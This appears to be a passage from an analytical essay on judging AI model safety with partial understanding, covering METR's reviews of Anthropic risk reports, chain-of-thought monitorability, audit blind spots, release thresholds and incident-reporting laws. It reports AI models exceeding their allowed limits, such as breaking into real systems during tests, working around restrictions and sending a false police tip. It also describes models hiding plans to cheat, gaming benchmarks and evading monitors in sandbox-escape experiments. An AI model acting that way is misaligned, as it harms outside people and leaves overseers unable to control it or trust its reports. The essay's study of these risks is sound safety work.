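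More internal evidence on evaluation awareness would have been useful. Anthropic argues that models' recognition of tests only partly undermines its alignment results. Mowshowitz replies that it would undermine them much more if a model were dangerous. The objection is strong because a harmless model has little reason to act differently when it recognises a test. The steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 measured how much recognition changed that model's behaviour, but they cannot show how much it would change a schemer's, because Sonnet 4.5 was probably not a schemer.

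Developers may also unintentionally train a model to do well on the tests. Claude raised this concern too when Anthropic asked it to review the risk assessment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) also complains that, across the industry, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

### What METR concluded

METR published its assessment of the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Reviewers can find weak reasoning this way, but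 they cannot establish that Anthropic ran its tests properly or reported everything important.

Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

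They were also not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and an assessment gives a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance that the risk is high only from 10% to about 8.6%.

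METR (2026) had already reached a similar verdict on a different danger in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It agreed because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research in key fields.

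By November METR had much more access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other AI developers. Outsiders therefore still can't check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

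### Why limited ability is a temporary argument

An argument from limited ability gets weaker as models improve, as Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. Anthropic's own report shows this improvement. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for the company's researchers, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic also says its assessment is limited because abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

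Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities. An invented example shows how much could change. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If it has one and nothing stops it, there is a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe, and safeguards would fail to prevent 5% of those catastrophes. The overall risk is

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001

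or 1 in 10,000. Strong covert abilities would make all three numbers worse. Passing the alignment tests would be less reassuring, so the chance of a hidden goal might be 5%. The model might have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and safeguards might fail half the time. The risk is then 0.0075, which is 75 times as high.

Now suppose the developer is 95% sure the model lacks these abilities. The overall risk is then about 1 in 2,100. Four-fifths of that comes from the 5% chance that the developer is wrong, so better safeguards against a weak model would hardly reduce the overall risk.

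Developers may also find it harder to know when the argument no longer holds. In METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Without a good test for an ability, a developer can't show that a model lacks it.

Once a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, its developer has to show either that safeguards would stop it or that it would not try.

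Part of Anthropic's case for its safeguards is that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that monitors would catch it at least once. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching the model each time it considers the plan, and it does so 50 times, the chance that they miss every instance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if the model is good at concealment and the monitors catch only 1% of instances, the chance that they miss all 50 is about 61%. Both calculations also assume that the chances of detection are independent, but a blind spot that hides one instance may hide them all.

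The safeguards also have to be running. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not cover 133 million chats by contractors. These classifiers protect against misuse, but monitors for misalignment could also fail simply because they don't cover some chats.

It is even harder to show that a capable model would not try to cause harm. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. Behavioural tests cannot answer this question if a model recognises that it is being tested, so knowledge of a model's internals could help most here.

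### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Monitors depend heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model that can solve only easy problems without writing out its reasoning would probably have to write out any complicated plan for sabotage. Anthropic used its models' poor results at unwritten reasoning to argue that the models lacked strong covert abilities.

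In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this protection was weakening. Leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments), recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The experiment measures ability and does not show that the models would try this unprompted.

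Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a likely reason why the trend will continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. If better pretraining causes this ability, developers will increase it whenever they improve pretraining, which is the usual way to make models more capable.

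Training can also make written reasoning less trustworthy. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic disclosed exposing its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a model under such pressure learned to hide its plans to cheat.

The institute had anticipated this problem in an earlier report. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts at AI developers, governments, universities and charities. It divided oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Written reasoning helps with all three. Without it, people can still watch what the model does, but they may not recognise a harmful plan until the model has carried it out. They would have to find any earlier sign in the model's activations.

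This makes internal methods more valuable but no more accurate. The institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. An auditor without the training data usually missed a planted goal, even with the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic cited in its risk report.

### What happened on real websites

People could check the earlier assessments against events in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the real internet.

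Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for METR. These contained the fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January. Anthropic therefore did not know about the break-in when it rated the risk of misalignment very low in February. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious.

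Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, although the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In all these tests, the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

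Anthropic first told Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the company later retreated from this position. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its security practices and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards.

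On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*.

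None of this contradicts the claim that the risk of catastrophe was low. Haiku 4.5 is a small model and did limited harm, which fits METR's view that limited ability was keeping the risk down. Anthropic had also correctly identified the underlying tendencies in its assessments, but it was much worse at predicting where they would cause trouble and how quickly anyone would notice.

The actions also fit poorly into Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe, which Mowshowitz criticises for focusing on intentional harm. He argues that dealing with the eight listed dangers is weak evidence about unlisted ones, because the developer prepared specifically for those on the list. The Castle Bravo calculation similarly relied on an incomplete list of reactions.

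Anthropic's staff could see these incidents in the transcripts once they looked in the right place, so they did not need better interpretability to discover them. Better interpretability could help explain why a model ignored a restriction, but a developer that is slow to read its transcripts can improve its oversight more easily by reading them sooner.

### Anthropic's goal for interpretability

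Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, includes a public goal set in February with a deadline of 1 October. The company promised that its alignment assessments would use interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also planned to test the whole assessment thoroughly, probably on deliberately misaligned models.

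Anthropic was highly confident that it could achieve the other parts of the goal but only moderately confident about the interpretability parts, partly because studying a new model's internals might take longer than the company was willing to delay its release. For models used internally, the official in charge of the safety policy could, and usually would, allow temporary use before the audit was complete. This exception is significant if, as Anthropic believes, internal use carries more of the risk.

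On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be most effective. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. But it did not say whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural tests had missed, which the goal had called for.

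Anthropic was much more specific about another goal that it removed from the Roadmap that day, which was to build an automated system at least as good as outside experts at finding ways past its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic reports that the system beat the experts on 23 of 24 combinations of question and safeguard and tied on the other. Anthropic could judge interpretability in a similar way by giving two groups of auditors the same misaligned models, letting only one group use tools that examine the models' internals, and counting the problems that only that group found.

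## Which standard the AI cases meet and what partial understanding can justify

Google and Anthropic have released models that they can only partly explain. Central banks and drug regulators also act without full explanations, but they have ways to compensate for what they don't know. The table compares all the cases on the same five questions.

| Case | What people know | What remains unknown | What fills the gap | How far the conclusion reaches | How errors come to light |
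|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Accounting relations, and the direction in which a rate rise works | How people will form expectations | Surveys, rival forecasts, judgement | A few quarters under similar policy | Monthly data |
| Approved drugs | Average effect in trials, and usually the target molecule | The steps to recovery, and rare harms | Randomised trials | Similar patients, doses and illnesses | Reports and later trials |
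| Nuclear weapons | Physical laws and old test results | Some stages of the explosion, and unrecognised effects | Simulations and partial experiments | Modest changes to tested designs | Inspections, but never ordinary use |
| Small neural networks | Formulas for most of the computation | Small deviations, and one disputed step | Running every input | No untested inputs remain | Others repeat the analysis |
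| Audits for planted goals | Sampled behaviour and some active concepts | Most of the computation | Success rates on known problems | Varies with how researchers planted the goal | Researchers reveal the answer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit | Directions that affect talk of tests and some misbehaviour | Why recognising a test changes behaviour | Steering, and comparison with older models | Differed among three kinds of test | Repeating the experiment on better tests |
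| Activation probes | The probe's arithmetic and its measured errors | Which concepts it relies on | Labelled tests, real traffic, hired attackers | Inputs like those tested | Users report wrongful refusals, but attackers stay quiet |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case | Scores on 16 stealth and awareness tasks | Whether the model did badly on purpose | An argument that severe harm needs both abilities | Immediate successors, for four months | Outside review and new tests |
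| Anthropic's risk report | Bad actions already seen, and poor results on covert tasks | Misalignment that appears only in rare circumstances | Many partial arguments, and judgement | The July 2026 models | Searches of transcripts, sometimes months later |

For large models, conclusions apply only slightly beyond the conditions tested, but customers use the models far outside those conditions. Developers therefore depend heavily on finding errors early, and the last column suggests that they are not yet good at it.

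### How close AI comes to each standard

Anthropic's risk report is the AI case most like macroeconomic policy. Anthropic used judgement to combine many loosely connected indicators and changed its rating from "very low" to "low" within six months. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers faster than a central bank can reverse the effects of a rate rise. But economists get new inflation figures every month, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to notice that a Claude model had broken into a real computer system. Developers could come closer to this standard by reading transcripts promptly, starting with few users and, as the Lucas critique suggests, keeping some measures out of training.

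Probes come closest to the pharmacological standard. Google's researchers compared several filters on the same requests and counted the errors, and Anthropic then tried its system on real traffic. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was also controlled, with random features as the placebo. Both kinds of evidence fall short of a good drug trial because they measure a substitute for the outcome that matters. Google counted flagged requests rather than prevented attacks, and Anthropic measured misbehaviour in invented scenarios. Developers could do better by running randomised trials of safeguards with real users and approving a model only for the uses they have tested.

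No large model comes close to meeting the physics standard. Large models have the required stability, but developers lack a complete list of processes and an agreed danger threshold. The closest AI case is the proof that a small network finds the largest of four numbers at least 95.3% of the time. Even there, the guarantee got weaker as researchers relied more on their explanation and less on checking inputs.

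A developer can therefore meet something like the pharmacological standard for a narrow claim, such as how many requests for help with cyberattacks a filter misses. Developers currently rely on the macroeconomic standard to claim that a general model is safe overall, even though some of the conditions that make that standard tolerable are missing.

### Setting the limit

Whether that is good enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a release brings a gain B if the model is safe and a loss L if it is not, while holding the model back brings neither. If q is the probability that the model is unsafe, the expected result of releasing it is

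(1 − q)B − qL

This is positive when

q < B/(B + L)

If the loss would be 99 times the gain (B = 1 and L = 99), the developer should release the model only if q is below 1%. The limit rises to 10% if the loss would be nine times the gain, and falls to one in a million if the loss would be 999,999 times the gain.

The answer also depends on whose gains and losses count. If the limit for society were 1%, a company that kept all the gain but bore only a tenth of the loss would calculate a limit of about 9%. This is a good reason not to let a developer set the limit alone.

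In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar argument about science in general. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this judgement should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

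Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that researchers take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. In animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, toxicologists have to decide how large a difference in cancer rates they will treat as real. A stricter standard leads to fewer false alarms but more missed harms, a laxer one does the opposite, and only a better experiment can reduce both errors.

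Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should assign them probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Henschen maintains in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have failed to refute this. The release rule seems to support Jeffrey, since an auditor can estimate q and leave B and L to whoever makes the decision.

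Douglas replies that scientists make many risky choices on the way to their results, and decision-makers never see them. The same happens in AI testing. When Google's researchers set the thresholds for their probes, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Anyone who uses the resulting miss rate to estimate q also adopts that value judgement, perhaps without knowing it. Jeffrey's division of labour is still a sensible aim, and auditors can get closer to it by reporting results at several thresholds.

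### Two clean audits and a shared blind spot

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious flaw. An audit catches 80% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance of a flaw is

qm / (qm + 1 − q)

where q is the chance before the audit and m is the share of flaws that the audit misses. Here q is 0.1 and m is 0.2, which gives about 2.2%. With a limit of 1%, the developer should not release the model yet.

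A second audit that fails independently of the first would miss a fifth of the flaws the first one missed. Together they would miss 4% of all flaws, and two clean results would leave a 0.44% chance of a flaw, which is below the limit.

Now suppose that a tenth of all flaws are invisible to both audits, perhaps because the flaws don't appear when the model detects a test. Each audit still catches 80% of all flaws, so it must catch eight-ninths of the visible ones. Together they miss all of the invisible tenth and 1/81 of the rest, or about 11% of all flaws.

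| Evidence | Flaws missed | Remaining chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100% | 10% |
| One clean audit | 20% | 2.2% |
| Two clean audits that fail independently | 4% | 0.44% |
| Two clean audits with the same blind spot | 11% | 1.2% |
| Any number of clean audits with that blind spot | at least 10% | at least 1.1% |
| Two clean audits with that blind spot, and a clean result from a different tool that catches half of all flaws | 5.6% | 0.61% |

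The developer could repeat the same kind of audit a thousand times and never get the chance below 1.1%. A much weaker tool would bring it below the limit if it caught half of the invisible flaws and half of the others. This is the strongest argument for partial interpretability. A tool that reads a model's internals doesn't have to be very accurate to be valuable, but it must catch some of what behavioural tests miss.

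Researchers don't know whether existing tools do that, and the AuditBench results suggest at least some shared blind spots.

These numbers are invented, and the real ones may be worse. If an audit of a real model caught 58% of flaws, the best success rate in AuditBench, a clean result would only reduce a 10% chance of a flaw to about 4.5%. Nobody has measured that initial 10% chance either. If audits also raised false alarms on a fifth of sound models, fewer than a third of the flaws they reported would be real.

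### Evidence that a system has no faults

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants have faced a similar problem for decades. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme positions. Supporters of the "statistical" position want an estimate of the failure rate from realistic testing, while supporters of the "perfectionist" position want evidence that the software contains no faults. By the rule of three, testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that aviation requires.

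The two positions can be combined by treating the absence of faults as something with a probability. Let p be the probability that a system has no dangerous fault, and f the chance that a faulty system fails each time someone uses it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the chance that the system gets through n independent uses without failing as

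p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not change. If engineers are 99% sure that a system has no dangerous fault, the chance that it never fails is at least 99%, however long people use it. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers a system that people will use 10,000 times. To be 90% sure of no accidents, its makers could show that it fails at most once in 100,000 uses, or that it is 90% likely to have no faults. Showing that failure rate would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

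A record of safe use is also worth more if the system may be free of faults. Suppose a system has run for a year without failing, and its makers want to know the chance that it will get through another year of equal use. Strigini and Povyakalo's formula gives the lowest value this chance could have, whatever the failure rate of a faulty system might be:

| Probability of no faults before the first year | Lowest chance of a second year without failure |
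|---|---|
| 0% | No guarantee |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |

Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aviation certification works. About 1,000 test flights cannot justify confidence in the hundreds of millions of flights an aircraft type may make. They may justify confidence in a few aircraft for six months, and if nothing goes wrong, that experience justifies confidence in a larger fleet for the next six. An AI developer that releases a model in stages could use the same reasoning, provided it starts with some evidence that the model has no serious flaw.

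### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

A component that may have no faults can also protect people from a complicated one. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. It was only required to work 999 times in 1,000. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to claim that it has no faults.

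Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out what such a pair can guarantee. Engineers usually cannot multiply the failure rates of two systems, because an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Experiments have found this even in programs that different teams wrote separately. But whether the simple system contains a fault is a fact about the whole system, and it is the same for every input. Learning that the complex system failed on one input does not make a fault in the simple one more likely. The chance that both fail is therefore at most

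p_A × p_B

where p_A is the chance that the complex system fails on a given occasion and p_B is the probability that the simple one has any fault. This bound is cautious, since it assumes that a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does.

Engineers then add C, the probability of a mistake common to both systems, such as a wrong safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 1,000 for p_A, 1 in 100 for p_B and 1 in 100,000 for C:

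0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

The pair then fails at most about once in 50,000 occasions, and half of that risk comes from the shared mistake.

In 2005, a shared mistake nearly left an airliner without usable fuel. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge generated the right commands for the pumps but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system blocked its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not classify the transmission fault as a failure. The plane landed safely in Amsterdam.

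### Could interpretability show that a model has no dangerous flaw?

Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning suits a claim such as "This model contains no mechanism for deliberately sabotaging code." The model may still make ordinary mistakes, because only dangerous failures count. Every user gets the same weights, so the mechanism is either present for all of them or absent for all of them. If developers could show that the claim is very probably true, it would cover millions of future tasks that they could never test.

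Partial interpretability cannot yet supply that probability. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of evidence that could. The first is a record of many similar products that were made by the same process and found free of faults. AI developers have no such record, since nobody knows which earlier models lacked hidden goals and each new model differs from the last. The second is evidence that a company's checks catch a high share of faults. Developers have only begun to measure that share, and their tests use planted goals, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

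Littlewood and Rushby also expect claims of perfection to be believable only for systems that are very simple or that engineers have formally proved correct, and preferably both. A large language model is neither. A probe is simple, but it wouldn't qualify because its arithmetic could be flawless while the quantity it calculates only roughly matches what developers want to detect. Littlewood and Rushby treat such a mismatch as a matter of reliability, because it varies from one input to the next.

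Developers have a better chance of making a strong claim about something simple outside the model, such as a mechanism that blocks all internet access. Even that mechanism needs checking, as the accidental internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed.

The multiplication is valid only if a fault in the simple system does not make the complex one more likely to fail. A scheming model might violate this condition by looking for a fault in the simple system and exploiting it, which a reactor's main computer would not do. In the worst case, the model acts only when it has found a fault, and the chance of harm is close to p_B alone. To use the lower figure, a developer would need evidence that the model cannot find such faults or would not exploit them. Knowledge of the model's internals might eventually help show that it would not.

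### Arguments for release on partial understanding

The most obvious argument is that waiting can harm people, as it harmed mothers when doctors doubted Semmelweis's handwashing. If a model would help doctors or scientists, people go without those benefits while its developer delays release to try to explain it. The release rule already includes these benefits in B. The argument is persuasive when someone has measured the benefit, but much less so when a company only expects one.

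Supporters of release can also argue that use produces evidence that no laboratory can. Confidence in aircraft grows this way, and drug regulators also depend on evidence from use. But a clean record supports a wider release only if a failure would have been visible and future use resembles past use. A model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger nobody has yet set off, or only when it has a better opportunity, would produce the same clean record as a safe model.

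Employees differ from AI models in ways that weaken another argument for trusting the models, which is that companies trust employees without understanding their brains. Employers have a lot of experience with how people behave, and one dishonest accountant does not mean that every accountant is dishonest, whereas a hidden flaw in a model is in every copy of it.

### Arguments against it

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Partial understanding can even be worse than none. Doctors prescribed the heart drugs encainide and flecainide because of a theory about extra heartbeats, and the drugs turned out to raise the death rate. Without that theory, doctors would have had no reason to prescribe them.

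The harm came from using knowledge of a mechanism in place of a trial that counted deaths. Developers can avoid the same error by using findings about a model's internals to add checks but not to remove any. A reassuring finding still deserves some weight, in proportion to how often the tool detects problems that exist.

Others, including Yudkowsky and Soares, object that some mistakes would leave nobody alive to correct them. The release rule supports this objection for losses of that size. If the limit were one in a million and the initial chance of a flaw were 10%, the audits together could miss only about nine of every million flaws. No auditing method has a record close to that. Disagreement about present models is therefore mostly about whether they are capable of such harm. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because of the models' limited ability.

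### Narrow and reversible uses

A developer does not have to choose between releasing a model to everyone and keeping it locked away. Suppose that a full release has a gain of 1 and a possible loss of 99, as before. A restricted release, limited to tested tasks and a few users, might keep 80% of the gain and reduce the loss to a tenth, or 9.9. The rule then gives a different answer for each range of q:

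| Chance that the model is unsafe | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Above 7.5% | Hold it back |
| Between 0.22% and 7.5% | Restricted release |
| Below 0.22% | Full release |

In the audit example, one clean audit left a 2.2% chance of a serious flaw, which is low enough for a restricted release. Two clean audits left a 1.2% chance if they shared a blind spot and 0.44% if they were fully independent. A restricted release is still the better choice in both cases, although 0.44% is below the 1% limit for a full release. Below that limit, a full release is better than no release, but a restricted one may be better still.

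Partial understanding can justify a restricted release long before it can justify a full one, but only if the restrictions reduce the loss a failure would cause. Withdrawing a coding assistant does not remove the flaws it has already inserted, so the developer would need customers to review the assistant's changes and be able to trace them later. Even a narrow use can lead to large losses if thousands of companies adopt the same assistant.

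Some decisions have no restricted version. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and other people can remove its safeguards. A model that helps train its successors may pass on a flaw before anyone notices. Barrett and colleagues note that getting from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. For decisions like these, developers need strong evidence that the model is incapable of severe harm, or that something simple and well tested would prevent that harm. Partial knowledge of the model's internals can support that evidence but cannot replace it.

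### Finding failures after release

A restricted release is safer than a full one partly because people can correct mistakes, but someone has to find them first. US drug law makes the manufacturer responsible for finding them, and three states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal drug rules | Serious, unexpected reactions | 15 days | The FDA judges the evidence before sale |
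| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | No independent audit required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | No independent audit required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Annual audit of compliance from 2028 |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois deadline comes from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the bill's final passage.

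The AI deadlines are as short as the drug deadline or shorter, but they apply to far fewer events. The FDA's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (2012) requires a drug company to consider any harmful event associated with its product, "whether or not considered drug related". One patient's unexplained liver failure is enough for a report, and the agency can look for a pattern across many reports.

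AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
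- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to events that cause harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Only the last category clearly covers a warning sign. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify, since it led to no known injury or huge loss. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests probably wouldn't either. Yet developers and regulators could learn from these events before something worse happens.

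The laws also do little about a developer that fails to look for incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that leaves its transcripts unread for seven months does not miss it. California does require large developers to publish how they identify incidents. US federal regulations (eCFR) require drug companies to have written procedures for surveillance and for evaluating and reporting what they find.

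Outsiders will learn little from the AI reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. In New York, a report needs to include little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, according to IRMI. The AI laws improve on drug surveillance in one respect, because they also apply before a product goes on sale. California and Illinois require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, which Anthropic considers the more dangerous use.

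Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier draft of California's law would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

The Illinois auditors will examine whether a developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They do not have to decide whether its models are safe. The law requires a developer to follow a published safety framework that covers ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. How well the developer understands its models is not one of them. A clean compliance audit would therefore do little to reduce q.

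The auditors will still have a legal right to the materials they reasonably need, which METR lacked when it reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument. The bill also bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from making their pay depend on the result. Illinois could build on this by having auditors test a developer's detection methods on models with planted flaws. That would give decision-makers a measured value for m, the share of flaws that an audit misses.
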